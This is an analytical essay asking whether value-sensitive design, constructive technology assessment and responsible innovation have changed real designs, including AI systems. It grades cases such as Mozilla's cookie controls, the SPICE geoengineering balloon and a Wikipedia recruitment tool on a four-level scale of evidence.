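# Value-sensitive design, constructive technology assessment and responsible innovation: have they changed how AI systems are built?

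## What do the three methods ask developers to do?

Value sensitive design (VSD), constructive technology assessment (CTA), and responsible research and innovation (RRI) are ways to bring ethical and social concerns into a technology's development while its developers can still change it. VSD began in the 1990s among American researchers who studied how people use computers. CTA came out of Dutch science policy in the 1980s. RRI, a framework for publicly funded research, is the youngest and gained support in Brussels from about 2010. People who work with these approaches assume that technology is not neutral, meaning that its social effects depend on how engineers design it as well as on how people use it.

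### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty with early intervention in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about the harm it may do to say which changes are worth making. By the time the consequences show, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). One of Collingridge's examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how firms designed cars and how people used them, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution. When the pollution became clear, whole cities were already organized around driving.

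Collingridge's practical advice for dealing with this dilemma was mostly about staying able to correct mistakes. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, favour technologies that still perform tolerably when someone has made an error, and prefer many small installations to a few huge ones that tie up capital and specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling observe that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they take up the advice. People using VSD, CTA and RRI concentrate mostly on the early period instead, trying to find out sooner what a technology might do, and to whom, so that they can make informed changes while it is still easy to change.

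### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, developed VSD with colleagues from the mid-1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) counts as a value anything that matters to people in how they live, and pays most attention to moral values. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel objects that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or sex, so a designer who simply collected preferences would build in that discrimination. In *Design for values* (2024), he therefore asks designers to consider which of the values people express are backed by good reasons, and to stay open to values that nobody mentioned.

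Value-sensitive design has three parts, which a team repeats and revises. A team might apply it to a phone app that reminds an elderly man to take his tablets and messages his daughter when he misses a dose. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the app will affect, which values are at stake, and what a word such as "autonomy" means for someone whose memory is failing. In the empirical investigation, it studies the people concerned through interviews, observation, surveys or other social science methods, to learn, for example, whether the father feels looked after or watched. In the technical investigation, the team may analyze existing reminder apps to see which values their features help or hinder, or it may build a new one. A finding in any of these parts can reopen the others. For example, if interviews show that patients hide the phone from visitors, the team's first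 idea of privacy was probably incomplete.

The father and daughter are direct stakeholders because they use the app. Indirect stakeholders rarely or never use the system but are still affected by it, such as the doctor's receptionist who takes the daughter's worried calls. Friedman and colleagues expect designers to give a reason for including or leaving out each group. *About VSD*, a web page that introduces the method, also distinguishes designers' own values from those the technology explicitly supports and those of the stakeholders, so that a team does not present its own preferences as the users' wishes.

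Developers can start from an existing list of values. In 2006 Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning published thirteen that often come up in the design of computer systems: privacy, autonomy, informed consent, trust, accountability, freedom from bias, human welfare, ownership and property, calmness, courtesy, identity, universal usability and environmental sustainability. They did not claim that the list was complete, and some items overlap. At least half are relevant to the reminder app. Without the list, a team might overlook calmness, but an app that sends six reminders a day may make users' days worse even if it gets them to take their tablets.

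The 2017 survey describes fourteen techniques for this work, some adapted from social science and others new. Value scenarios are stories about a system in use that follow its effects on indirect stakeholders and over longer periods than ordinary design stories do. Envisioning Cards are a pack of discussion prompts. According to *About VSD*, groups have used them in the United States to explore how mobile phones could keep homeless young people safe, and in East Africa to help design national health care systems.

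Values conflict with each other, and much of the method deals with handling these conflicts. Van de Poel distinguishes conflicts between values from conflicts between people. A lighter car burns less fuel but has less room for safety equipment, and that trade-off exists even if everyone involved agrees about everything. People can also disagree about whether a value matters to a design, how much it matters, what it means, or what it requires in a particular case.

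Designers facing two conflicting values can score both on a common scale and look for the best total. They can also set a minimum for each and accept any design that meets both, reinterpret one of the values so that they no longer conflict, or invent something that avoids the conflict. In the reminder app, telling the daughter about every missed dose would be best for safety, but telling her nothing would be best for autonomy. A team might reinterpret safety as requiring alerts for heart medication only.

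VSD has a technique for handling disagreements between people, called value dams and flows. Designers leave out features that some stakeholders strongly oppose (dams) and usually include features that nearly everyone wants (flows). Stakeholders can also bargain, though Van de Poel warns that a bargain may reflect the wishes of the powerful and neglect people who took no part in it.

### From "privacy" to something an engineer can test

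A value such as privacy is too broad to program directly. In a 2013 paper, Van de Poel addressed this problem with the value hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms for a particular setting in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Delft Design for Values (2018) notes that one of the paper's examples is chicken husbandry. The value of animal welfare leads to the norm that hens need enough living space, and that norm leads to a required floor area per bird, which an inspector can measure.

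The team building the reminder app must first decide what it means by privacy, and Van de Poel describes three conceptions. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can, store it anonymously where possible and delete it after a time. If privacy is control, the patient decides what to share, with whom and for what purpose, and the app must record these decisions in a database and provide screens for changing them. The third conception, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, holds that information should travel only where the customs of the setting make it appropriate. For example, most people are content for their doctor to see their medical records but would object to their employer seeing them. Designers who adopt this conception have to establish those customs beforehand and make the app's data flows follow them.

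Suppose the team chooses control. The chain could then run as follows, with a time limit invented for the illustration.

- **Value:** privacy, understood as the patient's control over information about himself.
- **Norm:** the patient decides who learns of a missed dose, and can change his mind.
- **Requirement:** the app sends dose records only to people the patient has named, and stops within one minute when he removes a name.

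An engineer can test this by removing the daughter from the list, waiting a minute, letting a dose lapse and checking whether the server sends a message.

Each step down the chain involves judgement. Each norm has to be a fitting response to the value, and the norms together have to be enough to honour it. Here the team would surely want a second norm about what the company itself may do with the records. The team also has to choose the figure of one minute, because it doesn't follow from the idea of privacy. A team can also work up the chain, starting from an existing requirement, such as a screen that locks after thirty seconds, and asking what it is for. This can recover a norm and a value that nobody had written down.

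VSD continues after prototype testing. Developers monitor the product after launch and redesign it where necessary, because values and their meanings shift once people live with it. Van de Poel's example is Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles. Bystanders felt that the device intruded on them even when it was not recording, so its designers had to consider privacy in shared spaces as well as data privacy.

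### Constructive technology assessment

Technology assessment began in the late 1960s as expert advice to governments about the likely consequences of new technologies. In 1984 a Dutch policy memorandum called instead for continuing assessment that would inform decisions while people were still making them. This led to the founding in 1986 of the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, later renamed the Rathenau Institute, where constructive technology assessment (CTA) took shape. After a 1992 evaluation the institute turned towards Parliament and public debate, and CTA developed mostly in universities.

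Johan Schot, a historian of technology, and Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, supplied much of the reasoning. In modern societies, one set of institutions promotes technology and another controls it afterwards. Those who control it therefore get involved late and know less than the developers. Developers perfect the hardware first, then check whether customers accept it, and finally whether it fits the rules. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, objects that this order treats customers' wishes and society's rules as fixed, when they form during development. Early telephone companies, for example, sold their service as a practical tool for business and the household and tried to discourage chatting. Their customers chatted anyway, and the companies took some time to see a market in it.

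CTA holds that wants, rules and hardware take shape together, and its central demand is that users, critics and regulators join the design process while all of these can still change. Schot insists that developers and these groups do the work jointly. In 1995 residents of Groningen held four intensive workshops on the city's traffic and produced several feasible new systems, but in Schot's view the essential thing was missing because the traffic engineers were absent. Companies that invite drivers to try a new car model and fill in a questionnaire about comfort and acceleration also fall short, because the drivers never get to say what the problem is.

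CTA sets requirements for the design process and leaves the participants to work out which outcomes are desirable, so a wind turbine does not count as a product of CTA merely because it is clean. Developers must anticipate social effects regularly instead of once, and keep the design flexible enough to postpone or reverse choices. They must treat each technical choice as also a social one, which Schot calls reflexivity. They must also learn, both by connecting known demands to design features and, at a deeper level, by questioning those demands.

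The usual tool is a workshop built on scenarios, and van Merkerk's *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (2007) describes one format in unusual detail. It concerned the possible uses in medical diagnosis of the lab-on-a-chip, a miniature device for chemical analysis. In the first of three steps, participants read two short texts, one on the history of the field and one on the science, so that an insurer and a chemist would start with some common knowledge. Each participant then built a personal scenario of the future during an interview of one to two hours. The interviewer made sure the scenario covered technical, economic, political and cultural matters, as well as the forces that might drive or block the development.

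The third step was an afternoon workshop in four rounds. Participants spent the first two discussing scenarios, or the issues on which their scenarios differed most. In the third they brainstormed technology options. Each option had to pair an application with a market or practice, such as a device for general practitioners that measures a protein indicating a heart attack. In the last round they scored the options for feasibility and desirability and argued about the scores, but they did not have to agree. Van Merkerk ran four such workshops and deliberately varied who attended. Two consisted almost entirely of scientists and companies, while the other two added health professionals, policy makers, a health insurer and a venture capitalist. Developers tend to see society as a series of obstacles to their project, whereas an insurer or a hospital can compare the project with other ways of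 solving its own problem. The mixed workshops brought these two outlooks together.

In other exercises, the organisers write the scenarios themselves. Researchers in the same Dutch nanotechnology programme did this for food packaging, where they had found a stalemate, with producers and retailers holding back because they could not tell how consumers would react or what regulators would demand. In the first scenario, laboratories and firms cooperate, but only niche products result. In the second, the prospect of strict rules drives small companies away, while large ones welcome the certainty and proceed cautiously. In the third, a consortium invites consumer organisations and risk researchers to join, which wins it legitimacy and further funding. Participants could recognise their own likely behaviour in these scenarios and reconsider it before committing money.

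### Responsible research and innovation

The language of RRI spread through European research policy from about 2010. In *Responsible research and innovation*, Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012) partly link its rise to a sense that existing policy had coped badly with ethically difficult innovations, such as genetically modified organisms. René von Schomberg, an official in the Commission's research directorate, proposed a working definition in the introduction to the European Commission's *Towards Responsible Research and Innovation in the Information and Communication Technologies* (2011). He defined RRI as a "transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive". Both are meant to consider whether the innovation and the products it brings to market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

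Von Schomberg based these three tests on European law. Ethically acceptable products comply with the EU's charter of fundamental rights and its safety standards, and socially desirable ones serve aims named in the EU's treaty, such as quality of life and equality between women and men. This largely settles the values before a project begins, unlike in CTA. His list of means is long and mostly familiar: technology assessment, privacy impact assessments, the precautionary principle, codes of conduct, technical standards, and demonstration projects in which companies, researchers and civil society plan a product together.

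In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a more procedural version, whose four dimensions became the common shorthand for RRI. A publicly funded project to develop the medication reminder can illustrate them.

- **Anticipation** means exploring several possible futures, including unwanted ones, without predicting which will happen. The researchers might consider what follows if health insurers start asking for dose records.
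- **Reflexivity** means examining one's own purposes and assumptions. Do patients skip tablets because they forget, or because the side effects are unpleasant? Stilgoe and colleagues wanted funders and regulators to question themselves in this way too.
- **Inclusion** means admitting new voices early. A patients' organisation would help to frame the proposal, before there is an app to comment on.
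- **Responsiveness** is, in wording that Genus and Stirling quote, the "capacity to change shape or direction" as values and circumstances change. The project might drop the alerts to relatives, or stop.

Funding brought these ideas to researchers who had never read about them. The European Union made RRI a theme across Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. The Dutch research council set up a programme on responsible innovation whose reviewers judged proposals on their relevance to society as well as their science. How much such conditions cover is disputed. Genus and Stirling warn that RRI could be reduced to deciding how best to carry out an innovation that powerful interests have already chosen, leaving aside the larger question of which innovation to pursue. They also find little in it about who is accountable to whom.

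### Who acts, when, and on what

Van de Poel groups VSD and CTA together because both aim to steer a technology constructively rather than judge it afterwards. VSD deals with specific products, systems and services, and mainly with moral values, while CTA covers a whole field of technology and any social concern that participants raise. RRI has the widest scope because it also covers the aims of the research itself.

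| | VSD | CTA | RRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The design team, after studying stakeholders | Developers, users, critics and regulators, usually with an independent organiser | Funders, and the researchers they pay, together with stakeholders |
| When | From the first concept through testing and use | Before a design hardens, and again as it develops | From the choice of research topic to the end of the project |
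| On what | A particular product or service | An emerging technology and the plans people have for it | The aims, conduct and products of research |
| Typical result | Design requirements | Revised expectations and strategies | Revised research plans |

The three methods also rely on different sources of authority. In value-sensitive design, the design team can act on its own findings within its budget. The organiser of a CTA workshop has no authority over the participants and depends on them to change their plans when they return to work. In responsible innovation, a funder can attach conditions to a grant.

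### General-purpose models

The reminder app has a known purpose, and one team can decide most of what matters about it. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, trains it for no single task. People then adapt it to many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about tablets. The organisations that adapt the model often did not make it. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models at or near the limit of current capability.

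Development happens in stages. In pre-training, the developer trains a neural network on an enormous body of text, and often on images and sound. For text, the network is mainly trained to predict what comes next, and as it improves it learns facts, languages and a good deal of skill at reasoning. The developer decides which data to gather, what to filter out, which languages to favour and how large to make the network. The resulting network has broad abilities but is unreliable as an assistant.

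Post-training turns the model into something people can use. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks whose results a computer can check. At this stage, the developer settles the model's manner, what it refuses to do and whose instructions it puts first. Several developers work from a model specification or constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave.

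Deployment makes the model available to users. The developer may do this itself through a chat service. Very often another company rents access, writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to databases and other software, and decides who may use the product and what records to keep. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and do more post-training, and the original developer has little control over what happens next.

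If a small firm rebuilds the medication reminder on a rented model, so that the father can ask aloud whether he has already taken the white tablet, the firm still decides whether the daughter gets a message. The model's developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model, may decide how long to keep a copy of the conversation. The firm's instructions and post-training done elsewhere both affect whether the model tends to repeat to the daughter what her father told it in confidence. Choices about pre-training data largely determine whether the model can reproduce a stranger's medical history from an old web forum, and the developer may have made those choices long before the firm thought of the reminder.

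## What would show that a method changed a design?

A team can carry out every step of VSD, or hold every workshop that CTA calls for, and then release the product it would have released anyway. Finding out whether the method mattered requires comparing the product, or the plans for it, with what the team would have produced without the method.

### Four levels of evidence

Claims that a method influenced a design vary greatly in strength, and four levels of evidence help to distinguish them. Suppose interviews with patients persuade the team behind the medication reminder to have it alert relatives only about missed heart tablets.

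1. The team recommends the narrower alerts in a report or an article. Nobody has altered anything yet.
2. The team changes a prototype. A research group that revises its plan of work also belongs at this level.
3. The change reaches a system that people use, so patients download an app with the narrower alerts.
4. The change reaches such a system, and there are grounds for thinking that it would not have happened anyway. Dated design documents might show, for instance, that the company meant to report every missed tablet until it saw the interviews.

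Level 4 does not require proof. The best evidence would come from two similar teams building the same product, with only one using the method, but few companies would pay to build a product twice. Instead, the evidence can be records from before and after the change, a comparable product made without the method, or testimony from someone with no stake in the method. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a feature that appears after a workshop may have been planned months before it.

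The scale combines how far a change progressed with how good the evidence is that the method caused it, but that evidence counts only at the top of the scale. A level 2 case can therefore have better evidence of cause than a level 3 case. Research that never leads to a product cannot score above level 2, even if the method clearly affected it. A high level doesn't mean that the change was an improvement.

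### The tests that CTA sets itself

Schot would instead judge a CTA exercise by its anticipation, reflexivity and learning. These criteria concern how people design, so how well an exercise meets them doesn't establish whether it changed a design. Two of Schot's own Dutch cases illustrate the difference between meeting the criteria and changing a design.

The first was part of a government programme on sustainable technology that began in 1993. People from companies, universities, supermarkets, ministries, and consumer and environmental organisations met three times to discuss new protein foods that might replace meat. The developers learned that they had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and redirected their research. Several of the companies and universities later started new research programmes. That is a level 2 result. By Schot's criteria the exercise was a partial success,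 because participants learned how to meet existing demands but never questioned them or discussed the values people attach to food.

The second case began in 1996, when the Dutch cabinet opened the planning of a new Rotterdam harbour to public debate. Schot finds that it met all three criteria, including the deeper kind of learning, because the controversy made participants re-examine whether the harbour needed to grow at all. Estimates of the extra land required ranged from none to 2,000 hectares. The government decided to build, and added measures and studies on matters such as moving polluting activities out of the harbour. Schot asserts that this "would never have happened without the open planning process", but offers no comparison with a harbour planned in the usual way. In addition, 71% of the participants surveyed said that citizens had had little influence on the outcome. Schot calls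 the process CTA in effect, but the organisers had not set out to do CTA, so even a proven result would mainly be evidence for open planning.

There is a serious case for counting learning as a result in its own right. CTA fixes no outcome in advance, so an evaluator has no target to assess participants against. Learning also outlasts the project. Members of the environmental and consumer organisations in the protein discussions felt better equipped to deal with biotechnology afterwards. CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, also counts laboratory researchers' recognition of their part in shaping technology as an outcome. An engineer might learn something on one project and use it at another company five years later, and an evaluation based on the four levels would probably miss it.

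So the scale undercounts slow and diffuse influence. But Schot also expects CTA to lead eventually to technologies that more people find acceptable and that do less harm. Evidence that participants learned cannot show whether the technologies improved in these ways. If that learning later changes a product, an evaluator can grade the change then.

### Why influence is hard to trace

Most accounts of these methods come from people who developed them or took part in the project. They know the work best, but they also have reason to credit their own work for whatever followed. Failures are seldom published. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) observes that collections of case studies in design research typically contain only successes, and proposes that the field collect its failures too.

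Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that VSD at first counted a description of the design process, together with the thing designed, as success, because many people had claimed that designers could not work with values explicitly. This was a reasonable answer to those sceptics, but it requires nothing beyond level 2. They still list what counts as evidence of success or failure as an open question. They also point out that a project may fail because of the method, an unskilled designer or a badly framed task. Success is just as ambiguous, since a gifted designer might have done as well without VSD. Two of the strategies they suggest would help: testing whether stakeholders find the results of VSD more acceptable than those of standard design, and trying VSD on projects where standard design has already failed.

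Work inside companies is even harder to judge, because the design documents and minutes that could show whether a method changed a design are usually private. The University of Washington's *Value Sensitive Design Theory & Methods* (2009), a web page on the projects of Friedman's laboratory, has an entry for VSD at Intel that contains only one sentence about applying the method and the words "Project information forthcoming". The laboratory last updated the page in June 2011. Confidentiality may not be why the details are missing, but without them outsiders cannot judge the project.

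Companies also change their products because customers complain, competitors add a feature or a regulator starts asking questions, and the result may be the same change a VSD team would have recommended. It can therefore be hard to tell whether VSD caused a change, and this problem affects one of its best-known early projects.

### Cookies in the Mozilla browser

Websites store small pieces of data called cookies in visitors' browsers, originally to recognise returning visitors. Other companies soon used cookies to track people across sites and build profiles of them without their knowledge. Around 2000, Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues asked what informed consent to cookies would require. They drew five criteria from research ethics: users should receive the relevant information, understand it, be competent to decide, decide freely, and have a clear chance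 to refuse.

The team then examined how two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, had changed from 1995 to 1999. Both had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more ways to decline them. But in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user, and neither browser explained what good or harm a particular cookie might do.

The researchers next redesigned part of Mozilla, the open-source code for Navigator. Whenever a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in a sidebar, red if the cookie came from a third party and green otherwise. Clicking the entry opened the controls for that cookie. Evaluations during development led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who are constantly asked for consent start to answer by rote.

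This case clearly meets level 2, because the team wrote working software whose features followed from the analysis. Evidence for level 3 is missing. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning call the work a "proof-of-concept project" and mention no release that included it. On the University of Washington page, the researchers say they will offer their changes to the Mozilla community and hope to see them in future releases. The page still had that wording in 2011, about a decade after the work.

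Even if Mozilla had later improved its handling of cookies, that alone would not have shown that the research was responsible. The researchers acknowledged in a University of Washington slide, *Some Conclusions from Our Work*, that the industry had made "a sustained effort" on cookie consent since 1995, and the improvements they documented in the two browsers came before their redesign. Good evidence for level 4 would be a feature as distinctive as the coloured sidebar in a released browser, or Mozilla's developers citing the research when they made a change. The same slide also describes a small instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which some remedies had become difficult or impossible because they needed changes outside the browser.

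### The SPICE balloon

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British research project on cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. As a small part of the project, the team planned a field trial in which they would float a balloon on a one-kilometre tether and pump about 150 litres of water, or two bathfuls, up a hose to it. The trial was controversial because it would have been, in the researchers' words, "the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK", though almost nobody thought it dangerous (Stilgoe 2015, *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*).

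The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of the project's public funders, required the trial to pass a stage gate, a review that can hold a project back until it meets certain conditions. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) developed their version of RRI partly through this work, so some of those who wrote up the case had helped to shape it. The gate was based on the dimensions of responsible innovation, according to a summary of their paper by the Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an Italian foundation, so the case counts as an example of RRI itself. Slides on the US National Academies website list the review panel's members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society.

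In June 2011 the panel approved the trial on conditions. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, explained in a blog post, The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Stagegate review* (2011), that the team had to consult more widely, make its publicity a two-way conversation, and further examine the wider context of the research. In late September, about two weeks before the planned launch, the panel recommended a delay. The day after the announcement, Watson wrote in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed delay* (2011) that the panel had prompted the decision and that the project's scientists and engineers supported it. The ETC Group, which had organised a campaign against the trial, claimed that its own letter had stopped the balloon. Geoengineering Monitor's *SPICE put on ice* reports both accounts. A scientist might well prefer to credit a review over a protest, and the protest may also have influenced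 the panel. Still, the panel's recommendation, the funder's power to enforce it and Watson's prompt acknowledgement make the delay a strong level 2 case.

The cause of the cancellation in May 2012 is much less clear. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Watson said that there were no international rules for such research, that someone had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project began, and that many team members had learned the details only a year into it. Working through these issues, he said, would take so long that the trial would lose most of its value to the project. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, instead blamed the funder, which had still not given the go-ahead: "we've decided we've had enough of waiting."

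Hunt was one of three people behind the patent application, according to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, while *A charter for geoengineering* reports that Watson considered the potential conflict of interest decisive. Nobody suggested that the applicants had acted improperly, and The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* notes that they had told the funders about the application before the £1.6 million grant was awarded. Stilgoe writes that the researchers called off the trial, citing their own concerns about intellectual property and governance, although he had worked alongside the project and might have been tempted to credit the stage gate.

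Without the panel's delay, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011, before the trial could be cancelled. But a patent dispute can stop a project that no panel has reviewed. The cancellation is therefore also level 2, though the evidence that the panel caused it is weaker than for the delay. The rest of SPICE went ahead almost as planned, and the engineers tested kites instead of the balloon.

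### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher joined an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado at Boulder as an "embedded humanist" to try to influence research from within. Fisher called the approach midstream modulation because it takes place while research is under way. It is a separate method from CTA and RRI but has much the same purpose.

Fisher's slides, published by CSPO, set out a simple protocol for discussing a decision with the researcher who is making it. The discussion covers how the researcher has framed the problem, what constrains or helps, which alternatives seem available, and what the researcher finally does. The aim is to make the decision more transparent and to ask whether it could be different. *Nanotechnology and society*, a web page that summarises the experiment, stresses that Fisher tried only to make researchers aware that they could alter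 their decisions and did not press them to. One researcher still altered several decisions as a result, and the conversations did not hamper the research.

That is level 2 again, but it has an advantage over the Mozilla and SPICE cases. Fisher was in the laboratory while people were making the decisions, so the account depends less on what they remembered or chose to say afterwards. But Fisher also invented the method, and the clearest changes came from a single researcher. Perhaps any attentive colleague who kept asking "why that one?" would have had the same effect.

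Fisher later extended the approach to other laboratories through a programme called Socio-Technical Integration Research. The abstract of *Socio-technical Integration Research* describes *midstream modulation* as relating changes in research to changes in researchers' awareness of its context. An evaluator can therefore combine Schot's interest in learning with a test of results by asking whether the people who learned something then did anything differently. In *STIR*, the programme's annual report to its funder, the US National Science Foundation, programme leaders Fisher and Guston (2012) describe new policies that could influence the content of science, "presumably for the better". Evidence that a decision changed would not establish that the change was an improvement.

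Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein report in *From Affect to Action* that hosts tend to see embedded researchers either as hostile outsiders or as insiders who have been won over, which often limits what the researchers can achieve. This probably affects the evidence as well, because people tell an outsider less and an insider has more reason to report that the collaboration went well.

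## Has value sensitive design changed any AI system?

None of the projects graded so far involved AI. Researchers who apply VSD to AI mostly work out which values a system, such as a drone or a diagnostic program, affects. Far fewer build one and let users try it. The best-documented exception is a tool that helped volunteers on Wikipedia find new members for their groups. It reached level 3 because people used it and its designers changed it in response to their complaints. An automated car and a medical prediction tool reached level 2, and a tracking app for people with dementia may have stopped at level 1.

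### What the reviews count

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) is the broadest of the literature reviews and covers technology of every kind. Winkler and Spiekermann gathered papers from 1996 to 2016 and could read 219 of them. Of these, 106 belonged to neighbouring fields and applied none of VSD's three investigations. The other 113 included 63 that only analysed values, 22 that dealt with individual techniques and 11 that proposed extensions. In the remaining 17, a team had developed a technology using all three investigations. One of these projects, on Mozilla's cookies, was also one of only four that reported any iteration between the investigations.

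Even in these 17 projects, it is often hard to tell how a value led to a feature. Three teams named a specific method for identifying stakeholders. Seven acknowledged that values might conflict, but Winkler and Spiekermann found only one structured method for dealing with the conflicts, value dams and flows. In 11 projects, the researchers reviewed existing technology for features that matched their values, such as encryption for security, but a team that had never heard of VSD might well have encrypted the data too.

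*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) is the main source on AI in particular. Cociancig and Heuer searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for abstracts containing the phrase "value sensitive design", and screened 474 studies published between 2000 and 2024. They kept 37 that applied the method to AI without altering it. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds. Autonomy was the most frequent value, in 17 studies, followed by privacy in 15. Only one study mentioned generative AI, and its subject was recommender systems and personal autonomy.

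Cociancig and Heuer used a broad test for an AI context, based partly on whether the text contained words such as "algorithm" and "model", so the 37 include work on virtual reality, augmented reality and a control interface for missiles. But they excluded any study that had built VSD into a method of its own, which many AI researchers have done. They also observed that researchers followed much the same procedure whether they were studying language software or military drones.

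Cociancig and Heuer counted just one study that reported repeating a design phase. That count is probably too low, because they also describe several teams that tested a prototype and refined it after feedback. Counting papers can also miss repetition when a team spreads its work over several publications, as the designers of the automated car did.

The reviews disagree more sharply about technical investigations, the part of VSD in which researchers examine or build the technology. Gerdes and Frandsen reviewed almost three decades of VSD in 2023 and asked in their subtitle, "What happened to the technical investigations?" Cociancig and Heuer cite that review and Winkler and Spiekermann's as evidence that VSD researchers often neglect technical investigations, but could not confirm this for the AI studies, more than half of which included one.

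The reviewers reached different conclusions partly because they looked at different papers. Winkler and Spiekermann selected only projects with a technical investigation, so all 17 have one. The neglect of technical work appears in the 63 papers they set aside, which only analyse values, so someone could cite the same review for either conclusion.

The other part is what counts as technical. Winkler and Spiekermann required projects to develop a technology. In most of the technical investigations that Cociancig and Heuer found, the researchers "translated" values into design requirements, usually without explaining how. For example, a Swiss study examined a proposed program for managing stress at work, which would use machine learning to estimate employees' stress continuously from data about their bodies and behaviour. The researchers surveyed 170 employees of an insurance company, found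 that they worried more about privacy and accountability when machine learning did the monitoring, and then derived requirements, including features that users could switch off. These requirements are useful to whoever builds the program, but written requirements are only level 1. AI researchers may well carry out technical investigations more often than earlier users of VSD did and still change few systems.

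Long, Novak and Walsh (2024), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, looked for elements of VSD in health AI studies, whether or not a study mentioned the method, because few people in health care know it by name. They searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for work from 2022 and 2023 and found 819 records. Nine qualified, but they should not be counted as nine uses of VSD. Six mainly identified values, and only two addressed prototyping. In one typical study, 23 intensive-care clinicians discussed how a screen should display an AI estimate of a patient's risk of becoming unstable. They said they would not give the estimate much weight until it had proved trustworthy.

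The most heavily used system among the nine was SnehAI, a chatbot that answers young people's questions about sexual and reproductive health in India. More than 135,000 people had exchanged 8.2 million messages with it. The researchers analysed what the chatbot allowed people to do and which social values that served, but only after it was in use, so its wide use is not evidence that their analysis shaped it. They offered guidance for similar chatbots, which is again level 1.

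### Recruiting editors on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers organise themselves into WikiProjects, groups that look after articles on a subject such as medicine or military history. At the peak there were about 2,157, but by July 2017 only 506 were active, and most of those had ten active members or fewer. In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), Zhu, Yu and colleagues describe a tool they built to recommend promising newcomers to the people who run these groups. Their method combines VSD with user-centred and participatory design, and Cociancig and Heuer treat it as an adaptation of VSD.

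The researchers had good reason to consult people first. Earlier automated tools had removed poor edits so brusquely that many well-meaning beginners left. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, introduced an image viewer that hid information about authors and licences. The fight that followed damaged editors' trust in the foundation's developers. By 2017 Wikipedia's rules warned that people who conducted disruptive research could lose the right to edit, a degree of power over designers that few groups of stakeholders have.

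Zhu and colleagues posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 WikiProjects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Many organisers wanted recruits who already knew the site well, but Wikipedia as a whole also needed to keep its beginners, who had the most to gain from a mentor. Some organisers judged a match only by whether a newcomer edited articles on the project's subject, but earlier research had found that newcomers with personal ties to a group's members also did well.

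The organisers also insisted on inviting people themselves. One told Zhu and colleagues that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". The team followed a rule much like value dams and flows, so they dropped the option of automatic invitations. The tool would only recommend people, and an organiser would decide whom to invite.

Where preferences differed, the researchers built several versions side by side. They wrote four ways of ranking newcomers:

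- counting a newcomer's recent edits to articles in the project's area;
- comparing the subjects the newcomer edits with the project's subjects, across Wikipedia's twelve main categories;
- counting the newcomer's messages to current members;
- comparing the articles the newcomer has edited with those that current members have edited.

The last of these divides the number of articles two people have both edited by the product of the square roots of their totals. If a newcomer has edited 25 articles, a member has edited 100, and they have ten in common, the score is 10 ÷ (5 × 10), or 0.2. The division stops very active members from looking similar to everybody.

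The researchers also ranked beginners, who had made 5 to 99 edits, separately from people who had made 100 to 999. In a single list, the more experienced newcomers would probably have crowded the beginners out. The separate ranking put a value into practice, giving beginners a fair chance of finding help, and anyone could check it by looking at the list.

Over six months the tool sent out four batches of recommendations. Sixteen organisers from 18 projects used it, received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. After the first batch, organisers complained that some suggested recruits were vandals or had received warnings or blocks, so the researchers added filters. The researchers also rewrote the explanations for each name and withdrew two of the four rankings because some organisers could not follow the reasoning behind them. They later restored one, the comparison of subjects,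 with a new explanation. After the second batch they raised the thresholds, so the simplest ranking required five relevant edits in the previous month instead of one.

This is clear level 3 evidence. People used the system, and Zhu and colleagues record what the organisers said and what changed afterwards. The case for level 4 is weaker. Almost any developer who asked for feedback would have learned about the vandals. The separate ranking of beginners is a better candidate, because a team that listened only to the tool's users would mainly have heard that organisers wanted experienced people. But Zhu and colleagues do not show what they would have built without the survey, and they were testing a method they had invented.

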